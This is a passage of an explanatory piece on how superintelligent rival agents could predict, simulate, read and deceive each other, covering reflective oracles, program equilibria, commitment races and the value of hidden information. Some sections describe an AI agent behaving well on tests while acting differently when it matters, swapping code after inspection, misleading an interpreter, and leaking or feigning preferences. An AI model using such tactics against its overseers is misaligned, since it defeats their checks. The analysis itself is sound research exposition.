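An agent can also use the oracle to find any program's output probabilities. It asks whether the probability that the program outputs 1 is above 1/2, then tries 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each question halves the remaining range, so 20 questions find the probability to within about one in a million. Because the agent never runs the program, it avoids the endless chain of simulations.

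Some programs can run forever without producing an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle splits the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in some proportion. The probability it reports for 1 is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5. This lets an agent make predictions about every program, including those that never stop.

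To choose between heads and tails, an agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2,

where V is the expected value of each choice on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether this probability is above one half. If heads is better the oracle says yes, and if tails is better it says no. If the two are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and the agent plays whatever it answers.

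In matching pennies, two agents that know each other's programs and choose in this way can only end up playing 50/50, the game's only equilibrium. The forum post *My take on higher-order game theory* describes what could happen to an agent that instead had to calculate its beliefs digit by digit. If its belief were exactly one half, it would keep calculating digits to find out which side was better and never decide, unless a tiny error tipped it one way.

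### What the oracle makes possible

Leike and colleagues used the set of all programs that can consult the same reflective oracle. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy. If a Bayesian agent considers the whole set, programs in the set can compute both its combined prediction and a best response to that prediction. Each agent can therefore give positive probability to a rival exactly as powerful as itself.

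Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this set out, because the set lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that, in each round t, queries the oracle about what program number t on a list of all programs is likely to do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list differs from this strategy in at least one round, so none can serve as its non-random counterpart.

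The way around Foster and Young's result is more delicate. The set covers only strategies that programs can follow, so nobody can add arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. The oracle also sets the missing probabilities for programs that never stop, which can shift an agent's beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answer is mathematically valid, but it depends on the oracle fine-tuning both agents' beliefs.

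The 2016 paper also stated that, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian agents in its setting would approach equilibrium in repeated games, but only if every agent knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it had not proved this claim or explicitly constructed the right set of strategies. They did both, and showed that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

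In their version, every agent's expected payoff eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best it could get against the others' actual strategies. In matching pennies, agents that care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian agent to start with an equilibrium strategy. For example, if its opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually played rock in similar games, it should play paper. The agents reach equilibrium only after learning has removed such exploitable patterns.

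Bayesian agents can fail badly if they also have to learn what game they are in, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example from matching pennies in which the matcher plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and its opponent always plays heads. Neither knows the payoffs, or even that it has an opponent. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. Its opponent wins only one third and could also do better. But each believes that departing from its routine would very probably mean earning nothing ever again, so it never tries anything else and never finds out that it is wrong.

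Both papers avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it now seems, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it try actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1, in any game that a program could describe. However, the agents learn only about situations that arise, so each may remain wrong about how its rival would respond to a move that nobody has made.

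For real rivals, trying things out could be very dangerous. The theorem compares an agent's results with the best it could still achieve from its current position. An agent that has provoked its own destruction meets this standard perfectly, because nothing it could do now would improve its results.

### Answers that never become final

Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. A program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, but there may be no way to tell when it has come close enough. For example, a program could try to determine whether another program ever stops by running it and reporting "no" until it stops, then "yes". The report will eventually be right, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" will later change to "yes".

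Their procedure for approximating an oracle has similar steps at every stage:

1. At stage k, it takes the first k questions on a list of all possible questions and fills in a table with the probability that the oracle says yes to each, in steps of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks the results for contradictions.
3. If it finds none, it moves to the next stage, where it adds a question and makes the probabilities more precise.
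4. If no possible extension of the table passes the check, it goes back and changes earlier answers.

The procedure revises each answer only a limited number of times, so the whole table eventually stops changing, but there is no way to tell from the procedure when an answer has changed for the last time. The number of possible tables also grows quickly. With ten questions, each probability can take 1,025 values, which makes more than 10³⁰ possible tables. A superintelligent agent could get through more stages than a person, but it still wouldn't know whether it had gone far enough to trust a particular prediction. Leike and colleagues hoped this work would lead to practical methods, but the procedure itself is not practical.

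Both rivals must also use the same oracle, and many oracles meet the definition. Suppose two captains are steering their ships toward a narrow channel. Each would rather go through first, but would much rather wait than collide. One oracle's answers could have ship 1 going first, and another's could have ship 2 going first. If the captains consult different oracles, each may be sure that the other will wait.

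Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems much less reasonable for two rivals with different origins. Like the common prior, it requires them to agree on something that neither can learn from the other. An agent with its own oracle could still learn to predict a rival that used no oracle, because the set includes every ordinary program.

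### Agents that predict themselves

A long contest also requires an agent to predict its own behaviour, because the value of a move now depends on what the agent will do later. The usual approach is to plan those later moves in advance, which takes more computation as the plan gets longer. Catt and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative called Self-AIXI, a variant of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe and plans the best response to the mixture of them. Self-AIXI instead predicts its future actions from a model of its own behaviour, and chooses the current action that looks best given that prediction.

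To learn about itself in this way, the agent's starting beliefs must include its own strategy. But that strategy depends on the beliefs, so this is the grain of truth problem with only one agent. Catt and colleagues assumed that the beliefs include the strategy, without giving a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set. They did not prove that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as an agent that plans, because the argument for that requires a further technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any combination of strategies and environments.

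The shared-oracle requirement is much easier to accept here, because an agent can use one oracle to predict both itself and everything else. An agent could therefore have a consistent model of its own future choices without having one of its rival's.

### Predicting the outcome instead of the moves

An agent that can't predict its rival's moves may still be able to predict their outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes this argument in *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, yet he is confident that it will arrive. He needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough, but he doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

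Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. He isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either player. But he still expects Kasparov to win. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

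This argument works because the players are unequal. The grandmaster also wants to win and plans well, so goals and competence alone would predict a win for both players. In the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Between players with equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. If two superintelligent rivals want opposite things and are equally able to achieve them, neither can use this argument to predict which of them will succeed.

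The airport example has no opponent. If an equally capable driver were trying to keep the car from arriving, the passenger would need to know more about both drivers' plans, the roads and who had started first to predict whether it would. Even without an opponent, an observer who misjudges the driver's goal will confidently predict the wrong destination.

An agent can still predict some outcomes when its rival is its equal. In matching pennies, neither player should expect to average more than zero against an equal. An agent can also rule out mistakes that it would easily have noticed in its rival's place, such as a chess move that allows immediate checkmate. And if both rivals want the network they depend on to keep running, each can be fairly confident that it will keep running, even without knowing how the other would respond to each possible fault.

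Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable for an observer in some domain if the observer can't hold all the agent's possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner on the chessboard but not in the wider world, since the beginner knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the board.

Two equals are less likely to surprise each other with a kind of move the other could never have thought of. But an agent that knows all the possible moves may still be unable to predict which one its rival will choose, as in matching pennies, where there are only two. Outside such simple games, a rival may also know of an option that the agent has never discovered. More computing power would help both agents find such options.

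## Simulating the rival or reading its program

An agent that can't predict its rival by observing it may be able to obtain the rival's program. It could then simulate the rival by running a copy of the program to see what it will do. This isn't possible against a person, but two superintelligent rivals that run as software would each have to consider doing it and consider that the other might do the same.

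### Three kinds of access

An opponent model learned from past behaviour predicts what the rival will do in situations like those it has already faced. An agent with a runnable copy of the rival can also test it in situations that have never occurred. Source code shows the rule that produces the behaviour, including any response to an input nobody would think to try.

| Access | What it reveals | What the rival can keep back |
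|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Likely moves in familiar situations | Anything that has not yet affected its behaviour |
| Runnable copy | Moves in any situation the agent can set up | Responses to inputs the agent never tries |
| Source code | The rule behind every move | Data stored elsewhere, and consequences that are too hard to work out |

In the two-table game, suppose the row player chooses Top three times in four under Table A and one time in four under Table B. The column player has the row player's program, but not its memory of which table the lottery picked. By running the program on each table, the column player can learn both frequencies, which it needs to interpret the real moves. It still gives each table a probability of one half until it sees a real move.

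The column player could learn which table is in use by running a copy of the row player with its memory intact. Over a hundred runs with fresh random numbers, the copy would choose Top about 75 times if the table is A and about 25 times if it is B. If the row player's strategy is the same for both tables, the column player would have to read the copy's memory instead.

A rival's random choices are harder to learn by simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simulations that reveal the rival's actual move from those that reveal only the odds. If a robot playing rock-paper-scissors picks its move with a random number generator that the simulator can't predict, the simulator learns only that each move has a probability of one third. If the robot's owner instead chooses at random among three robots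 that can each play only one move, simulating the chosen robot reveals the move. A rival that expects to be simulated should therefore make its random choices as late as possible.

A copy also shows the rival only as it was when the agent copied it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) note in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. Simulation also works only if the simulated agent can't tell it from reality, which they expect to become harder to arrange as AI agents grow more capable.

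More computing power helps with some of this by allowing more test runs and more realistic surroundings. But, as with inverse planning, working out an equal's choice can take as much computation as making it, so neither rival would have enough computing power to simulate the other in millions of situations.

### Paying to check before trusting

In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is considering hiring an AI system from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she hires it and it cooperates, she and Bobble earn $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she doesn't hire it, neither gains or loses anything. Bobble would earn more from defecting once she has hired the AI, so she doesn't hire it.

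Now Bobble shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI at a cost of 7. If the simulation shows that it will cooperate, she trusts it, and otherwise she walks out. Write d for the probability that the AI defects. Alice expects

25(1 − d) − 100d from trusting it blindly, and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating it first.

These are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7%. She would stop checking if Bobble defected less often than that, and Bobble would then have a reason to defect more.

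If Alice simulates with probability s, Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and 150(1 − s) by defecting, so it is indifferent when s is 5/6. In this equilibrium Alice simulates 5/6 of the time and trusts blindly the rest. She earns 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 on average and Bobble earns 25, whereas both had earned nothing before.

Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. The cost doesn't appear in the equation for s, because she has to keep Bobble indifferent, and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. If the cost falls from 7 to 1, she still simulates 5/6 of the time, but Bobble now defects only 1% of the time, and her average gain rises to 23.75. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump, the simulator can keep the same strategy as the cost changes, while the simulated player's strategy changes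 in proportion.

The old outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating isn't worth 7 to her, so she walks out without checking.

All of this assumes that the simulation reveals what the AI will actually do. In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues studied a similar game in which the simulation reveals only the probability that it will cooperate. In this game, cooperation gives Alice and her partner Bob 20 each, defection takes 100 from Alice and gives Bob 100, and Alice gives up 2 if she simulates Bob's robot. After simulating it, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83%, so Bob has no reason to send one that cooperates more often. But at 83%, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot, so she can't recover the 2 she gave up to simulate it, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

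Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, in a way the robot can't detect. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only when the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to meet that standard. At 88%, Alice earns about 5.9 from trusting, more than the simulation cost of 2. In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot, but with simulation at this cost, 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially without checking, and both make a profit.

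### When simulation hurts

Alice and Bobble both gain from simulation because cooperating benefits them both. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit. Kovařík and colleagues proved that adding simulation to such a game never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off, however much simulating subtracts from the simulator's payoff. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it. A right guess wins 1 point and a wrong guess loses 1, so the guesser averages −0.8. If it can give up 0.5 points to simulate the other player's choice, it wins every time and nets 0.5. A rival whose interests are completely opposed to the agent's therefore won't willingly share its code. But if the player picking the number can draw it at random in a way the simulator can't predict, the guesser won't simulate and averages −0.8 again.

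In other games, being able to simulate can hurt the simulator itself. Kovařík and colleagues' commitment game has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| Row player's choice | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player therefore chooses Down and gets 2, and the column player gets 1.

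Now suppose the row player can simulate the column player with no deduction from its payoff. A column player that expects this can choose Right. The row player sees Right in the simulation and best responds with Up, so the column player gets 2 and the row player gets 1. Without simulation, choosing Right didn't help the column player because the row player couldn't see the choice. Simulation makes the choice a commitment, which the row player has to take as given.

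This is a second equilibrium. The first still exists, because a column player that expects not to be simulated will choose Left. But it is fragile, and it disappears if someone pays the row player to simulate. The row player would do best to prove that it can't simulate, which may be difficult for a superintelligence with a copy of its rival's program.

Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, after which one of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. There are about 457,000 possible passwords and the penalty for a wrong guess is severe, so the other partner doesn't try. If that partner could easily simulate the choice of password, it would steal the money. The first partner would foresee this and refuse the project. A simulation that revealed only the odds of each password being chosen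 would leave the password safe, and in 2024 Kovařík and colleagues proved that in some games of this kind, such a limited simulation is better for the players' combined welfare.

### Commitment races

The row player loses because it adapts to whatever it sees. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this gives agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions a reason to commit as early as possible. Suppose one of the two captains approaching the narrow channel locks the rudder so that the ship can't turn aside. If the other captain learns of this in time, he or she will wait. So each captain wants to be the first to lock the rudder.

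An agent commits "first" if it fixes its choice before it has learned, or worked out, what the other will do, regardless of clock time. This pressures both agents to commit before they have thought much, and if each does so without knowing about the other, the ships collide. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. He argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing this outcome, though he doesn't claim it is the likely one.

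Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligent agent might not foresee the disaster in time to choose a better commitment, because it has to commit early, when it is less wise than it will later become. More computing power doesn't clearly help, since the agent may be reluctant to use it to think about its rival.

Another reply is that agents can make early commitments unprofitable. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide and get nothing unless they agree. One commits to demanding 6. The other thinks 5 each is fair, so it accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5. This policy also keeps the chance of conflict small when agents honestly disagree by a small amount about what is fair. An agent that sincerely thinks it deserves 5.5 will have its demand accepted about 91%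 of the time.

The policy discourages only a rival that takes it into account before committing. A rival that committed early to avoid being influenced will still demand 6, and both will get nothing one time in six. That commitment may even have been reasonable at the time, if the rival expected most agents it met to give in.

Agents could also agree that announced commitments become binding only after a delay, during which each can withdraw its own in response to the other's. But this can start a new race over who decides last, and the rivals would first have to agree to the rule.

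The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that a superintelligence could resist such influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw days later, and now claims only that the proposal might prevent a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster. Nobody seems to have a general solution.

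### Programs that read each other

Researchers have found several ways to stop the regress that arises when each agent's program starts by running the other's. They usually study program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

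In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both would then cooperate and earn 3. A player that submitted anything else would face defection and earn at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. The method avoids the regress because the programs compare text instead of running each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace it to papers from the 1980s.

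Tennenholtz proved that programs of this sort can support any achievable combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the other were trying to minimize its payoff. In a zero-sum game, only the ordinary equilibrium payoffs meet this condition, so two players of matching pennies would still average zero. Reading each other's programs therefore helps only when the rivals have some interest in common.

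The programs also have to match exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other. Two rivals with different origins would have to agree in advance on the exact text of the program.

### Running the other program with a small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that bases its move on what the rival program does. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it runs the rival program with its own source code as the opponent and copies the rival's move.

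If both players submit this program with ε at 1%, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, but each program in the chain has a 1% chance of cooperating without running anything. The chain contains 100 programs on average and has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 500. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. A player whose program always defects earns 5 in the 1% of cases where its opponent cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

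The two programs can have different code, and neither has to analyze how the other works. But each needs a copy of the other that behaves as the real program would and eventually stops. The computation would also be substantial for two superintelligent agents, since an average chain involves about 100 complete decisions. An agent with more computing power can use a smaller ε and so lose less to a defector.

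The program responds only to the other's most recent move in this imaginary series of games. To let programs respond to earlier moves too, Cooper and colleagues gave both programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without running a simulation. If the count is three, it runs both programs on shortened versions of the list, where the counts are zero, one and two. It then has a history of three rounds to respond to, and a simulated program has no information about how many rounds will follow its own.

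With a shared list, these programs can support nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, and they also work with three or more players. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that rely on simulation can't support all of those outcomes without a shared list. Two rivals would have to get the list from a source that neither controls.

Private random numbers also cause trouble here, because the simulator can't reproduce the draw that the real program will make. In the design by Cooper and colleagues, if a simulated program reads its own private random numbers, the simulator receives a special mark instead of that program's move and can punish it for randomising in secret. The mark appears even if the numbers didn't affect the result, because no general method can determine whether they did.

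### Cooperating by proof

A program can also reason about its rival's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, and defect otherwise. Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

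1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P had a proof, each program would find it in its search and would cooperate. So if P has a proof, P is true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 by examining the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

The proof is finite, so neither program has to follow the chain of "it cooperates if I cooperate" forever. A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, but Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the argument still works if that limit is large enough. The programs can differ, but they must be able to reason about each other's code and use a proof system that never proves anything false. A program with such a proof system is never exploited, because it cooperates only when the other does.

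Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out many such encounters and checked the results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. One of these encounters, between DupocBot and CupodBot, had been an open problem. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and in their proof system it turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot is never exploited, so it defects and CupodBot, which cooperates by default, loses even though both search equally hard for a proof.

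Some facts about a rival are true but take too much computation to prove. Consider a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer shows that it will. Similarly, an agent may need a longer search to prove that its rival's search failed than the rival's search took. Nobody knows how much longer in general. This could be an obstacle between equals, because neither has much more computing power than the other.

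Cooper and colleagues mention a more immediate difficulty, that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models instead of proofs to interpret the other player's program approximately. An interpreter that only estimates what a program does loses the guarantee against exploitation, and a rival could write its code to mislead the interpreter. Language models can also write programs for these games, and when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested them in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, some of the strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.

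### When each side sees only part of the other

Rivals would rarely see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. A cautious program might cooperate if it is at least 90% sure that its rival is one that provably cooperates with it. Without the rival's code, however, it can be exploited, because the distribution may be wrong.

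Researchers tested eight simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma, using simulated populations where the programs that earned more became more common. When the programs had full access to each other's code, every population ended up cooperating. When the researchers varied how much the programs could learn about each other, cooperation generally rose with transparency, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was low. They acknowledge that such results depend on which programs they include. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

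Duclaux and colleagues also proved that partial access can be useless. Suppose each player could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes whichever action the player chooses. Then the pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks its program at random, have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect.

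If an agent only tests a copy of its rival on chosen inputs, the rival can behave well on every test and differently on the input that matters, if it can tell which inputs are tests. More computing power allows more tests, and more bandwidth allows the rival to hand over more code. Neither helps if the rival can replace the program after the inspection without the agent noticing.

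## Hiding one's own knowledge, and noticing deception

A rival that shares its program can still withhold its data, which may include what the agent most wants to know. But a secret is of little use unless its holder acts on it, and those actions give the other side evidence to learn from. For example, an agent that has broken its rival's encryption gains nothing if it never acts on the messages it intercepts, but if it reacts to every one, the rival will soon change the keys.

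Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out what such a secret is worth, in research on gradual disarmament for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In gradual disarmament, neither side knew how much it would gain or lose from a given agreement, so each had to learn what it could from the other's actions. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, only one side has private information, as in the two-table game.

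### What the row player's secret is worth

If the row player uses its knowledge openly, it plays Top under Table A and Bottom under Table B. In the first round the column player can only guess, so it picks the wrong column half the time and the row player averages 1/2. That first move reveals the table, so from then on the column player chooses Right under Table A and Left under Table B, and the row player earns 0.

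Suppose the row player ignores what it knows and tosses a fair coin to choose its row. If the column player chooses Left, it loses 1 only when the table is A and the coin picks Top, which happens a quarter of the time. Choosing Right gives the same average loss. The row player wins an average of 1/4 per round, however long the game lasts, and the column player learns nothing.

The row player could also leak a little information by playing Top, for one round, three times in four under Table A and one time in four under Table B. It earns 3/8 in that round, 1/8 more than with the coin. But the column player now gives one of the tables a probability of 3/4. When the column player's belief in Table A is p, the row player can earn at most p(1 − p) per round without revealing more. That maximum is now 3/16, down from 1/4. The row player therefore gains 1/8 once and loses 1/16 in every later round,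 so two more rounds cancel the gain.

A cleverer leak can't do much better. If the column player chooses Left with probability 1 − p, then in any round the row player's gain over p(1 − p) is exactly half the average shift in the column player's belief. As in Aaronson's proof about agreement, a belief confined between 0 and 1 can't keep shifting by large amounts. Over N rounds, the row player can therefore average at most

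1/4 + 1/(4√N).

For a single round this comes to 1/2, which is what the row player earns by using its knowledge openly. For 100 rounds it is 0.275, and for 10,000 rounds 0.2525. If both players know which round is the last, the row player can toss coins until then and use its knowledge openly in the last round, because the other player will have no later round in which to exploit what it learns. Two rivals that expect to go on competing have no known last round in which to do this.

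### Defence without a model

The column player can protect itself even if it doesn't know the row player's strategy and so can't work out how likely each table is. Since it sees both players' choices, it can keep a running average of what it would have lost if the table were A, and another for B. It tries to bring both averages down to 1/4.

Suppose the column player's average loss is 0.30 under Table A and 0.27 under Table B, which is 0.05 and 0.02 above the target of 1/4. The column player chooses Right, which is safe under Table A, with probability 5/7 and Left with probability 2/7. If the row player plays Top, the column player's expected loss is 2/7 under Table A and zero under Table B. If the row player plays Bottom, it is zero under Table A and 5/7 under Table B. When the tables are weighted 5 to 2, in proportion to the excesses, the expected loss is 10/49 in both cases, or about 0.20,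 which is below the target. The averages therefore drift back towards the target whatever the row player does.

This method goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell, and Renault covers it as approachability. The column player never finds out which table is in force and needs no model of its opponent. In the long run it still loses no more than 1/4 per round under either table, even to a rival with far more computing power.

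### The general rule

Aumann and Maschler's result covers any pair of tables. Let u(p) be what the row player would earn per round, with both sides playing as well as they can, if neither knew the table and both gave Table A a probability of p. This is also what an informed row player earns by hiding everything. Its long-run average when it uses its knowledge as well as possible is

cav u(p),

the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. With two tables, the rule can also take the form

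cav u(p) = the maximum of λu(p₁) + (1 − λ)u(p₂), where λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ = p.

This second form describes the row player's strategy. The row player's first move shifts the column player's belief from p to p₁ with probability λ, or to p₂ otherwise, and after that the row player reveals nothing more. It can choose any two beliefs whose average, weighted by those probabilities, is p, so they can't both be higher than p.

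In the two-table game, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the row player does best to hide everything. Now change every 1 in the tables to −1, so that the row player loses 1 where it used to gain 1. Hiding everything then earns −p(1 − p), which is −1/4 when p is 1/2, while using the knowledge openly earns 0. Under Table A, for example, the row player always plays Bottom and never loses anything, even if the column player notices. A secret that only helps its holder avoid losses can therefore be worth using openly, but one that helps it exploit the other side usually has to be at least partly hidden.

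### Revealing part of a secret

In a classic example from this theory, the best plan is to reveal one's knowledge only partly. The column player now has three choices, and each entry is again the amount it pays the row player.

| Row player's choice | A, Left | A, Middle | A, Right | B, Left | B, Middle | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

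If the row player reveals which table is in use, the column player chooses Middle under Table A and Left under Table B, and loses nothing. If the row player reveals nothing, the column player chooses Right, where gains and losses average out to zero.

Suppose instead that in the first round the row player plays Top three times in four under Table A and one time in four under Table B. It then repeats the same row for the rest of the game. The column player's belief in Table A moves from 1/2 to 3/4 if it sees Top and to 1/4 if it sees Bottom, and its choices have these average costs:

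| Belief in Table A | Row player repeats | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (everything hidden) | Either row | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Top | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Bottom | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (table revealed) | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At a belief of 1/4 or 3/4, the column player can't hold the row player's payoff below 1, so the row player's long-run average rises from 0 to 1. The graph of u(p) has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and dips to 0 between them, while the concave function above it stays at 1 between the peaks.

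The row player has revealed about 0.19 bits of a one-bit secret. It now plays Top every round under both tables, so the column player's belief stays at 3/4 however many rounds follow.

The opening move points to the wrong table one time in four, and the column player knows this and allows for it. If the column player responds to Top by choosing Middle and Right equally often, the row player averages 1 under either table, so a misleading opening earns no more than an honest one. Under Table B, a row player that opened with Top could switch to Bottom and average 3 for a round, but the column player would then learn from the switch which table was in force.

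Finding the right amount to reveal gets harder as the number of possible tables grows. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, studied how to solve such games by computer. They describe a choice between exploiting information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage. More computing power would let a superintelligent agent handle many more tables, but an equally capable rival could do the same calculation and would arrive at the same value.

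### Feigned interest

The theory assumes that the column player plays as well as possible. A player that misjudges how its rival chooses can do much worse. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens in a simulation of a buyer and a seller.

The buyer picks up one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and the distance it has to walk counts against the fruit's value. The seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each, and the buyer has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits always add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

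A naive buyer takes whichever fruit is worth more to it after subtracting the steps needed to reach it. If it walks 8 steps for the apple, the apple must be worth more than 8 to it, so a trusting seller charges just under 8.

A buyer that reasons one level deeper considers what the seller will infer from its choice. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Taking the orange would gain the buyer 0.5, but the seller would then charge about 9 for the next orange. So the buyer takes the apple and loses 0.5. The seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1, and prices both fruits at around 5. In this simplified calculation, which assumes nobody makes random mistakes, the buyer gives up 1 on the first choice and saves about 4 on the next orange.

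The deeper buyer also misleads the seller more subtly, by passing up apples that are barely worth the walk. A naive buyer takes an apple 7 steps away if it is worth more than 7, but the deeper buyer takes it only if it is worth at least about 7.5. The seller then underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and charges less for them.

A seller that reasons one level deeper than this buyer knows about these tricks. If the buyer takes an apple that is very close, the seller ignores the choice, because a deceptive buyer would take the apple whatever it preferred. If the apple is the more distant fruit, the seller treats the same choice as strong evidence that the buyer prefers apples, since the buyer had a reason to pretend otherwise.

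The buyer at the next level of reasoning can manage only small deceptions, and only when the fruits are about equally far away. In other cases it has to behave much like the scheming buyer below it, because otherwise the sceptical seller would overprice the buyer's favourite fruit. Alon and colleagues suggest that in settings like this one the benefits of deeper reasoning level off. Their seller protects itself by discarding evidence, so it also learns less from buyers that have nothing to hide.

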